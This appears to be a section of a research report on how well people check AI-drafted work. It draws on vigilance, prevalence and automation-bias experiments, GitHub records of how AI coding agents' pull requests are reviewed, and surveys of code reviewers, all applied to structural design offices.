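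Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, argue that keeping watch is demanding, whereas psychologists had long blamed the decrement on boredom. People in vigilance experiments report a high mental workload and growing distress, and ultrasound measurements show that blood flow in the brain changes as performance drops. Helton and Russell (2015) describe the underlying theory, which attributes the decline to a reduction in specific mental resources rather than a general loss of willpower. The cause matters to an office manager because overload would call for less work, not the more varied work that would suit boredom. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, doubt that any single explanation will cover every case.

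They also describe a long dispute over what declines. In signal detection theory, a person may miss a fault because of low sensitivity, meaning they can't tell a faulty item from a sound one, or because of a strict criterion, meaning they notice something odd but want stronger evidence before reporting it. Many studies find that the criterion becomes stricter during a watch. It is less clear whether sensitivity also falls, partly because a few minutes of daydreaming can produce the same figures. A firm could correct a strict criterion by telling checkers to query anything doubtful, but that wouldn't help a checker who isn't paying attention.

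### When errors become rare

The prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search artificial baggage images and varied how often a target was there. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

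Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much stronger evidence before they reported one. Their criterion for reporting a target shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity showed no clear change. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower, but there is little doubt about the direction of the effect.

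A stricter criterion, meaning that the checker needs stronger evidence before querying a document, can be reasonable. Suppose that sound and faulty documents look three standard deviations apart to a checker. If the checker misses 7% of the faulty ones, signal detection theory implies that about 6.4% of the sound ones will get a false query. If the criterion is strict enough that the checker misses 30%, false queries fall to 0.7%. In 1,000 documents, 10 of them faulty, the stricter checker avoids about 57 false queries and lets two or three more faulty documents through. That is a good trade if a false query does as much harm as a missed error, but a terrible one if the missed error is a beam with too little steel.

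The effect also depends on feedback. In many experiments a computer marks every answer at once, so searchers keep learning that "nothing there" was right. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in those experiments and think these experiments may overstate the effect in workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were right. In one set of experiments they describe, people looked for cancerous blood cells. Without feedback, neither novices nor experts became significantly more reluctant to report the cells when they were rare.

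Structural checkers may never hear about an error they missed, but the designer will soon tell them about a false query. This imbalance could make them reluctant in the same way as the marked searchers, although Caruso and colleagues' comparison did not include feedback on false alarms alone.

Rarity can also lead people to flag too much. Caruso and colleagues report that when people sort items into categories without feedback, and one category becomes rare, they start to count doubtful cases as members of it. Someone checking AI drafts that contain very few errors might similarly start to query wording and line weights.

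### Fewer errors, worse checking

A lower detection rate can still leave fewer errors. Suppose half of an office's packages contain an error and its checkers miss 7% of those, so 3.5% of all packages reach the client with an error. If AI drafting reduces the share of faulty packages to 1% and the checkers now miss 30% of them, only 0.3% reach the client with an error. That is about a twelfth as many, even though the checkers are about four times as likely to miss a faulty package.

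The total also depends on volume:

| Situation | Packages | With an error | Share missed | Leave with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People draft | 1,000 | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| AI drafts, same volume | 1,000 | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| AI drafts, ten times the volume | 10,000 | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| The same, with a tenth of the checking time for each | 10,000 | 100 | 89% | 89 |

If every package still gets a full check, slightly fewer faulty packages go out at ten times the volume than before AI drafting. In the last row, total checking hours stay fixed and the exponential curve applies. The checks then find very little, and two and a half times as many faulty packages go out as before AI drafting.

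The example also assumes a fiftyfold drop in the share of drafts with an error. If that share fell only from 50% to 10%, 70 of the 10,000 packages would go out with an error even if the checkers still missed only 7%, twice as many as before.

The checks also become harder to justify. If each check takes four hours, an office spends about 9 hours of checking for every faulty package it catches when people draft, and about 570 hours when AI drafts the same volume. Managers who see that figure may cut the checking, and the last row of the table shows what could happen if they do.

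Real packages are unlikely to be this clean for some time. In the earlier worked example, a package contained more than three errors on average, so a checker would nearly always find something. But a particular kind of error can be rare even in a document with many errors. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a luggage-search game with 78 different illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A checker who regularly finds wrong dimensions might therefore stay alert to them but miss the one support that the model wrongly treated as fixed.

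### Advice from a machine

Searchers in the prevalence experiments work unaided, whereas a person who checks an AI draft starts with an answer on the page. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Complacency is a related failure, in which people monitor a machine too little because they trust it. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of research on both, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A senior engineer with designs to finish and a queue of AI drafts to check is in that position.

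The clearest experiment on wrong advice comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

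| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the wrongly advised cases wrong. The table has no results for readers working without advice, so it does not show whether they would have done better alone. If an inexperienced reader would have rated 70% of cases correctly without help, the suggestions would help on average only if fewer than about one in six were wrong, and in the experiment three in ten were.

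Automation bias could be worse in engineering than in reading mammograms. A radiologist can judge the whole image without the suggested rating, but a checker working from the brief and the draft would have to redo some of the design to get an equally independent view. On the other hand, the checker's job is to look for faults in the draft, while the radiologists were looking for disease and may have taken the suggestion as help.

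Fluent text could make bad advice more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern about generative AI but identifies no study that tested it directly. An experiment from the same month, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave trainee radiologists a language model's risk estimates, some of them wrong, each with a written interpretation. It counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched a wrong estimate, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone. A similar experiment with engineering calculations would need to compare its result with how often engineers make the same mistake unaided.

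Correct AI advice can also help much more than wrong advice hurts. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, people interpreted images, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. At the overall rates, the AI's advice would do more harm than good only if it were wrong nearly three times in four. This is weak evidence about bridge drawings, but it suggests that checkers are often right to trust a good model.

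### How a drawing differs from a radar screen

Mackworth's pointer skipped in an instant, and anyone who looked away missed it. Drawings and calculations remain available, so an engineer can put one down and come back to it later. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for radiology, where experts study a complex image until they choose to move on.

This freedom carries a risk, because the checker has to decide when to stop. Caruso and colleagues describe a theory of visual search in which people have one threshold for reporting a target and another for giving up. A checker who hasn't found a serious error in months may stop sooner, even when no other documents are waiting.

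Part of the prevalence effect seen in laboratories may not apply to engineers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that searchers who answer "absent" hundreds of times can press that key out of habit before they have finished looking. An engineer who signs off a set of calculations after four hours is not responding out of habit in this way, though one who ticks forty identical beams in a schedule might come close to doing so.

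In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare targets. An engineer whose mind wanders while checking a document can reread the page, but only if they notice the lapse.

Checking also involves more than watching a pointer. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, distinguish vigilance, like driving on an empty motorway, from the more intensive attention needed in city traffic. Checking a connection against the analysis is closer to driving in city traffic, but it is unclear whether that protects the checker from missing errors. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that when people monitored between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours,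 their detection hardly declined, although they missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, watching three displays at once made detection decline from the first signal. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* also leaves open how far findings from dull, easy laboratory tasks apply to offices.

A checker can find an error in a design without recognising it by sight, because the loads must add up and the drawing must agree with the calculation. A baggage image offers no such context. But a searcher in the laboratory knows what the target looks like, while a checker can't be shown a picture of an omission such as a missing air duct.

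Unlike a volunteer searching for a T among Ls, an engineer who misses an error may lose a licence or be prosecuted. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that motivation can reduce the prevalence effect, so engineers may do better than volunteers. Fear of the consequences does not prevent every miss, however, since wartime radar operators had more at stake than most engineers and still missed submarines.

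These differences make the laboratory percentages poor forecasts for a design office. Of the three effects, the prevalence effect seems the most likely to carry over, because it also appears in trained radiologists and airport screeners, who study images that stay in front of them. Automation bias could plausibly carry over for the same reason. The vigilance decrement is the least likely to, because an engineer who feels tired can usually take a break.

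### Remedies and how well they worked

There is good evidence that breaks counter fading attention. Shalev reports that a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes of Mackworth's test restored performance completely. In another experiment, described by Klein and Feltmate, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Such interruptions take up about a tenth of the session, which is a small loss if the alternative is an hour of half-attentive reading.

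Urging people to concentrate has a poorer record. Mackworth telephoned some people after an hour to encourage them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Shalev calls the message motivating, but Klein and Feltmate credit the interruption and report that urging people to be attentive had no effect. Mackworth also told some people to be on high alert whenever a second display showed an aircraft in a danger zone, but this made no difference. A memo urging careful checking will probably do less than a scheduled break.

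Breaks don't make errors less rare, and the tendency to miss rare targets has been hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises a study in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of searches with many targets and immediate feedback raised the detection of rare targets, and it also produced more false alarms. The evidence on slowing people down is mixed, as Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which enforced delays did reduce the shift in criterion.

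The failure of paired searchers is surprising, because a second reader helped so much in Hatton's workshops. This may be because faults were plentiful in the workshops, whereas both baggage searchers in a pair had learned to expect nothing. A second reader of AI drafts with very few errors may therefore help less than Hatton's figures suggest.

Planting test errors is a way to make errors less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, people missed fewer rare targets when searches with known targets were mixed in with the ordinary ones and they were told how they had done. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the planted ones. An office that planted only wrong bar diameters would probably make its checkers better mainly at finding that kind of error. In *Comparing Breast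 Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen every image.

Planting errors in engineering documents has an additional danger, because a planted error in a live drawing is a real error until somebody removes it, whereas a planted image does no harm if a screener misses it. The office would need a list of every planted error and a person responsible for removing them, or it could use old projects that nobody will build from again. Either way, it would learn what share of known errors its checkers find.

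Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers falsely told searchers they had missed targets, which made them readier to report one. In a mammography task, exaggerated reports of misses led people to report too many targets. An engineering firm could hardly do this for long before its checkers found out and stopped believing even accurate feedback.

The most practical remedy for automation bias is for checkers to form their own answer before seeing the AI's. Participants in the radiography experiment answered first, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy by far less than the gap between right and wrong advice in Dratsch's study. The two studies used different tasks and different readers, so answering first may explain only part of the difference. Researchers would have to randomly assign participants in a single experiment to answer before or after seeing the advice to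 isolate the effect.

Before opening the AI's calculation for the office beam, a checker could form their own answer by estimating the depth and bending moment from the brief. This takes a few minutes with the rules of thumb that Hanson collected, and gives the checker figures that did not come from the model.

Even then, agreement with the draft can make a checker too confident. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, then reconsidered after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, it was often because the output showed something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A checker whose rough estimate matches the draft has good reason to be more confident about the beam's depth, but not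 about the duct, which the estimate didn't cover.

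## Project records of how AI-written code is reviewed

The people in those experiments knew they were being tested. Software is the best place to look for evidence from ordinary work, because AI drafting spread early there and projects keep detailed records. Many projects use GitHub, a website that stores code and logs every pull request (a proposed change) with its comments and approvals.

### The AIDev dataset

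*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five AI coding agents had opened on GitHub by 1 August 2025. A coding agent is an AI program that takes a task, such as a bug report, edits the files and submits the result. The five are OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), the dataset identifies the agents' pull requests by the GitHub accounts the agents use, by labels on the requests and by traces in the saved changes.

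Most studies use only the part of AIDev that covers projects with more than 100 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. This part contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects, and also includes review verdicts, comments, the changed lines and the order of events. It does not record how long anyone spent reading or whether the code was right. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced the dataset, added 6,628 human pull requests from popular projects for comparison.

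About two-thirds of the AI requests were meant to change what a program does. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) counts 14,450 new features and 8,106 bug fixes, along with 3,887 changes to documentation.

### Who reviewed the requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted who had reviewed these requests and compared AI and human requests in the projects that had both.

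| | AI requests, all projects | AI requests, shared projects | Human requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In the shared projects, people took part in reviewing almost the same share of AI requests as of human requests. Most AI requests came from other projects, where 74% had no recorded review. The 61% therefore depends more on which projects used agents than on how reviewers treat AI code.

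In the shared projects, 26% of people's comments on AI requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on human requests. People could therefore participate equally in both kinds of review but evaluate AI code less, although an instruction to fix something may still follow a careful reading.

Duma and colleagues also had to count a request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had read and approved it. This could leave out many reviews. At a company that other researchers studied, about half of all requests received a human approval with no comment.

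### Acceptance and waiting time

In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that 28.3% of AI-generated pull requests merged within a minute. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) reports how many of each agent's pull requests were merged.

| Written by | Requests | Merged | Merged within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 43% |
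| Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 0.1% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 1% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | not given |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 3% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | not given |

Codex accounts for about 98% of the instant merges. The median instant merge changed 68 lines, which would take about 20 minutes to read at the recommended code review rate of 200 lines an hour, so nobody can have properly reviewed most of these requests between opening and merging them. But Codex users can read a change in Codex before opening the request, so some may have checked their own changes without GitHub recording it.

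The other four agents had fewer of their requests accepted than people did. Reviewers may have been catching bad code, but projects also reject requests for other reasons, such as someone else having already solved the problem. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejected AI requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Reviewers may still have spent time on the rest.

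Once a request needed discussion, its waiting time depended partly on its size. Kraishan found that Claude Code's requests, with a median of 495 changed lines, waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review. The other agents' requests were much smaller and waited one to four hours. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that requests written by bots and reviewed by GitHub's AI reviewer were less likely to merge and took longer.

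Dao and colleagues predicted which requests would attract the most comments and reviews, almost entirely from the size of the change and the files it touched. The fifth of requests they ranked highest included 69% of the most demanding ones. Selective checking needs a forecast like this, but a request that attracts many comments does not necessarily contain a serious error.

### Review in 2026

AIDev's data end in the summer of 2025, and review habits have changed since. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the histories of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of merged AI pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human pull requests, which stayed at about 14%. The median merge time for AI pull requests rose from about 20 minutes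 in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026, while the median for human pull requests rose from about five hours to eight.

One would expect the opposite if AI requests were simply overwhelming reviewers. The records don't explain the change. Projects may have become more careful, or the mix of agents may have shifted towards those whose requests rarely merge instantly.

The result also depends on what counts as a review. In 40% of AI requests, averaged over projects, the only person in the discussion was the developer who had asked the agent for the work. If that developer counts as the author, someone else took part in 25% of AI requests, compared with 48% of human ones. If the agent counts as the author, about two-thirds of AI requests had an independent reader, which is higher than the human figure. The first count is the right one for a design office, because the person who prompts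 a model and submits its draft is responsible for preparing the work, so that person's review is a self-check.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined how much reviewers wrote in 2,135 projects from organisations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code a typical regular contributor submitted nearly tripled. In June 2026, someone other than the author still reviewed 79% of merged requests without traces of AI and 71% of those with them. But human comments per thousand lines had fallen from about 4.0 in early 2024 to 1.8 on requests without traces of AI and 1.4 on those with them.

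Much of the drop comes from larger requests, though Bodkin and colleagues take it as a sign of reduced attention. Based on their monthly figures, the average reviewed request without traces of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the comments on it fell only from about 1.5 to 1.1. The line counts include generated files, so reviewers may not have needed to read some of the extra lines. If they did have to read them and had no more time per request, they were reading over 60% faster, and the evidence on reading speed suggests they would miss more.

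People reviewed a much smaller share of merged requests from 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 requests in at least one quarter. That share fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026, when these accounts supplied about 15% of all merged requests. Nobody checked how many of their requests were AI-written or routine. In projects active throughout the period, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' merged requests in June 2026, so newly active projects probably explain much of the fall.

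### A company that set out to double its output

Volunteers run many open-source projects and can leave pull requests unread, but a company can pay people to review them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests at one software company with several hundred engineers, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, using AI tools that the company paid for without limit.

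By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many requests as in early 2025, about 90% of them AI-written, but only 1.5 times as many human reviewers. The share of requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages understate the change because there were 310 requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. On that scale, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The worked example with 40 checking hours showed the same pattern.

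AI requests also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than other requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of correction, so He and colleagues think the extra time went into reviewing rather than repairs.

In that example, doubling the load doubled the number of escaped errors per package. The load per reviewer at this company also doubled, but the share of requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI request merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature.

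The rate of reversals may have held steady because the AI drafts contained fewer errors, or because AI reviewers and automatic tests caught the errors that people no longer did. Perhaps human review had never caught many of the faults that lead to a reversal. These measures may also have missed errors, since nobody counted service failures or customers' bug reports. Even at a steady rate, total faults rise when volume triples, and the researchers estimate that reversals per developer rose about 1.4 times. The company's record is still the best evidence against a simple prediction that thinner review quickly produces visibly worse software.

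Other companies report the same pressure on reviewers. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, describes engineering leaders worrying about it, though without measurements.

### Faults found after merging

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched more directly for errors that review had missed. They followed merged pull requests from AIDev for 30 days and looked for later requests that repaired them. They first counted any later bug fix that changed one of the same files, which gave a rate of 22.9% for AI requests. Then two people labelled a sample of the fixes and an AI model judged the rest. Counting only the fixes that repaired the specific change lowered the rate to 4.5%.

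Over the same months, 3.68% of 2,012 AI requests needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI requests, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39. It is fairly clear that AI requests needed fixes more often, but unclear how much more often.

A higher rate of fixes doesn't necessarily mean worse drafting. About 70% of the fixes to AI pull requests came from the same agent that wrote the original code, and a developer who can get a repair in minutes may merge early and correct later. That practice is reasonable for a web page but dangerous for a bridge. The study also counts only faults that someone noticed within a month and repaired through another pull request.

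The number of commits (separately saved changes) in a request was the only thing a reviewer could see at the time of merging that distinguished requests that later needed a fix. Within the same project, a request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix. An office could treat many revisions to a drawing as a similar warning sign, but nobody has tested this.

Kraishan, using much the same data, got a more favourable result for AI. Within 90 days, 6.1% of merged Codex requests were reverted, or undone, compared with 11.5% of human ones. The rate for Devin was 14.5%, and the other three agents were close to the human rate. But in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study, Codex had the highest rate of verified fixes of the five agents, at 5.5%.

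Part of the explanation is that undoing a change is different from repairing it. The comparison groups also differ. Kraishan took the human requests from 810 projects that also had AI requests, but most of the AI requests came from other projects, where people may rewrite bad code without reverting it. Kraishan also identified reverts from the messages on later changes to the same file, and some of those may have undone something else. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked their own loose matches, only about one in five requests with a candidate fix had a real one. Their comparison within projects is therefore more trustworthy.

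Kraishan searched the added lines for patterns that pose a security risk, such as a password written into the code. At least one appeared in 2.9% of AI requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, though its requests were far longer. A pattern search finds only the patterns on its list, so it provides little evidence about the wrong assumptions that a structural checker worries about.

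### Complexity before and after adoption

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared projects before and after they adopted coding agents, using projects without agents as controls. It measured complexity, meaning how hard the code is to follow, and warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults. In projects where agents were the first AI tool, complexity rose by about 35% and warnings by 18%, while lines added each month rose by 77%. In projects that already used AI-assisted editors, complexity rose by 43% without a clear gain in output.

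*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that the increase depended on whether a project kept written instructions for its AI tools. Complexity rose by 53% in projects with the least developed instructions and by 27% in the others, while warnings rose by 24% and 14%, respectively. Well-run projects are probably more likely to write such instructions, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference.

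Complex code can work well, and many warnings are harmless. But code that is harder to follow probably takes longer to check, although none of these studies measured reading time.

### Other explanations for the figures

Requiring 100 stars removes most toy projects, but a popular project can still have one maintainer and no other reviewers. Some changes may also be too simple to need a second reader. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most requests people had made with AI closed without explicit review, and suggests that many were easy jobs.

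Unlabelled AI use is a bigger problem for the comparisons. Duma and colleagues had to remove 1,044 requests from the human sample, about one in six, because agents or other bots had written them. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of requests in the second quarter of 2026, but they call this a minimum because some tools leave no mark and some ways of merging erase it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, which labels AI work itself, the figure was about 90%. If many "human" requests are partly AI-written, the two groups will look more alike than they really are. The small gap in review rates is therefore less reassuring, and the true gap in later fixes could be larger than 1.62.

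The models have also improved a great deal, so the fix rates from 2025 are probably out of date. The September 2026 models were much better at drawing a house than those of a year earlier, while the AIDev requests date from before August 2025, and only 459 of those in the popular projects came from Claude Code. The review records are more recent, running to April 2026 for the company and June 2026 for the AI developers' projects. Reviewers don't have more hours when models improve, and people may submit more.

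### From software projects to design offices

A design office is more like the company than like an open-source project, because it employs its checkers and chooses its own workload. The company's experience shows that employing reviewers does not by itself ensure that review keeps up with output. But the company was unusually keen on AI, and it had set a public target for volume without a matching target for review. An office that limited its output to what its checkers could handle might have very different results.

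Late in the study, the company began to let AI review and approve some changes automatically. In a design office, the law does not let an engineer in responsible charge hand over approval like this. Silent approval is harder to rule out, since an engineer can also seal plans without reviewing them in detail, as in case 86-02.

Software firms can also find out fairly quickly whether they have cut review too far. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, half of the fixes that arrived within a month came in the first week. A firm can let AI check more of its code, watch for failures and restore human review if they rise. A design office would wait far longer for its results, so the company's steady reversal rate, even if it is good news for software, is weak support for checking structures less.

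## Surveys of code reviewers, engineers and safety staff

Project records show who approved a change and when, but not whether that person read it as closely as they wanted to. Reviewers can report that in a survey. The most detailed survey so far covers software developers, and the surveys of engineers include much less about checking.

### Before and after AI at a software company

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, studied a large multinational software company that gives its developers wide access to AI tools. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft. The team interviewed 24 developers, choosing most of them for their heavy review load. They then emailed a survey to a random sample of people who had commented on code in the previous six weeks, and analysed 2,590 responses from July and August 2026. The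 median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing.

Of the 825 people who compared their workload with the time before authors used AI, 56% said that keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Between 242 and 317 people answered each of the more specific comparisons:

| What the reviewer experienced | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI | Now at least half the time |
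|---|---|---|---|
| The request was too large | 60% | 13% | 47% |
| The author could not explain a change | 49% | 26% | 24% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% | 35% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% | 41% |
| The code looked right but was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% | 27% |
| The author should have caught the problem | 35% | 28% | 31% |
| The request lacked evidence of testing | 34% | 34% | 40% |
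| The same mistakes appeared in many requests | 24% | 32% | 23% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% | 33% |

The changes in the last two rows are improvements. Newman and colleagues found no clear change in problems the author should have caught or in evidence of testing.

"More often" could mean more times a week or in a larger share of requests. If respondents meant times a week, a reviewer with twice as many requests would see twice as much subtly wrong code even if AI wrote no worse than people. The flat result for testing would then mean that the average request came with better evidence than before. If they meant a larger share, AI drafts contained more hidden errors and were about as well tested.

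Reviewers also can't report errors that nobody has noticed. One interviewee described an AI-written fix for mail software that solved the original problem but would have disrupted how people normally view their mail. The team noticed the disruption only after merging the fix.

Authors who can't explain their changes are a bad sign for design offices, where a structural checker often needs to ask what the analysis assumed. These answers suggest that people submit AI drafts without knowing what the drafts assume. Reviewers also lose the author's track record as a guide to how closely to read. One interviewee used to read less rigorously when a colleague had a record of writing code that worked, but now checks every request as closely as an intern's.

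### What reviewers look for now

Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as a change's design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. This shift could help reviewers check AI drafts, whose errors in the engineering tests were mostly wrong assumptions and missed changes. But a structural checker who considers only the overall design would not notice bars of the wrong diameter on a drawing.

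The shift is safe only if something else catches the small errors. At this company AI does much of that work, and 82% of respondents had used it for reviewing. Of those who answered questions about its effects, 78% said AI had made their reviews better and 4% said worse, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% said slower. Yet 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that they had relied on AI and not looked closely enough themselves.

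In one group of respondents, 78% reported that AI reviewing tools had led to better reviews. In a separate group, 47% said they fall short of the thoroughness they want more often than they did before AI wrote the code. The tools could be helping reviewers without fully making up for the extra code.

People who used AI for review were slightly more likely to report difficulty keeping up (a weak correlation of 0.16), and those who used it often reported no less difficulty than those who used it rarely. Newman and colleagues suggest that a heavy workload leads people to adopt AI, which is plausible because one interviewee built a review agent for that reason. If so, the tools may save time even though their users report slightly more difficulty.

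Respondents also chose the two most helpful remedies among those they had used or seen. The most popular was expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it, which 41% had used or seen and 27% put in their top two. For assigning more people or hours to review, the figures were 31% and 11%. Blocking oversized requests was also chosen by 11%, though only 18% had used or seen it, so a larger share of those familiar with it chose it. These are opinions, and nobody measured whether the remedies reduced errors. An office could still easily adopt the first remedy by asking whoever submits an AI-drafted calculation to check it and sign for that check.

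### The people who didn't answer

Newman and colleagues emailed 28,130 people. About 9% gave usable responses, and only 6% finished the survey. With 825 answers, the sampling error on the 56% is only about three percentage points either way, but a large sample doesn't correct the bias if the people who answered differ from those who didn't.

If developers who found review harder were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, the 56% among respondents would correspond to 39% of all the developers. For "harder" and "easier" to be equally common among all the developers, those who found review harder would have to be two and a half times as likely to answer as those who found it easier. The result for subtly wrong code is more fragile, since a ratio of about one and a half would be enough to cancel it. The bias could also run the other way, because the busiest reviewers may have had no time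 for a survey.

The sampling method also left out anyone who approved requests without writing a comment. If some of these people hardly read the code, the survey missed the reviewers whose habits matter most.

Another weakness is that respondents may misremember conditions "before AI", which could be years ago. Practitioners' estimates of the cost of design errors were many times higher than one contractor's recorded rework costs, although the two measured somewhat different things. Answers about the present depend less on memory. Of 911 respondents, 62% agreed that keeping up had been difficult over the previous six weeks, and 18% disagreed. This fits the records of the company that set out to double its output, where the number of requests per reviewer doubled.

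The answers about thoroughness are harder to check against records, because they depend on how closely the reviewer wanted to read. Someone who distrusts AI code may want to read it more closely than a colleague's, and feel they have fallen short even when they read as much as before. The 47% is therefore good evidence that reviewers feel strained, but weaker evidence that they are reviewing less carefully.

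The choice of respondents can reverse a result. The interviewees, who had heavy loads, complained that they kept seeing the same mistakes and that authors didn't address their comments. In the broader survey, both problems had become less common. An engineering firm that asks only its busiest senior checkers about AI may similarly get a gloomier answer than if it asked all its staff.

### Who bears the cost of a review

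Reviewers on open-source projects face a different pressure because these projects accept work from strangers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 239 people from 31 countries. Since AI-written requests had become common in their projects, 78% had seen more requests to review, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a problem for 61%, including 26% who called them a major one.

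The researchers argue that AI makes a change easy to produce, but somebody still has to explain it, test it and take responsibility for it. If the submitter doesn't, the reviewer has to. Reviewers in the survey try to return this work to the submitter. Two-thirds want a request to pass its automatic tests before they start, and 57% want a clear description. 65% of reviewers are more likely to postpone or skip a request if its AI-written description is vague, and 51% are if the request is very large and not clearly divided into parts. Only 19% apply the same conditions for starting a review no matter who wrote the code.

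Respondents also said how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its tests. For simple tidying, 86% would probably accept a person's change and 74% an AI's. For a rewrite meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, the figures were 52% and 20%, and for security-sensitive code they were 8% and 5%. Rahman and colleagues call these gaps upper bounds, since the AI question always came second and specifically mentioned additional human explanation.

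Some respondents said they read AI code more carefully than before. One used to skim routine code and tests but now checks them most closely. In the GitHub records, however, people helped review about the same share of AI pull requests as human ones in shared projects. Both could be true if reviewers look harder at the AI requests they do review, but respondents may also overstate how careful they are.

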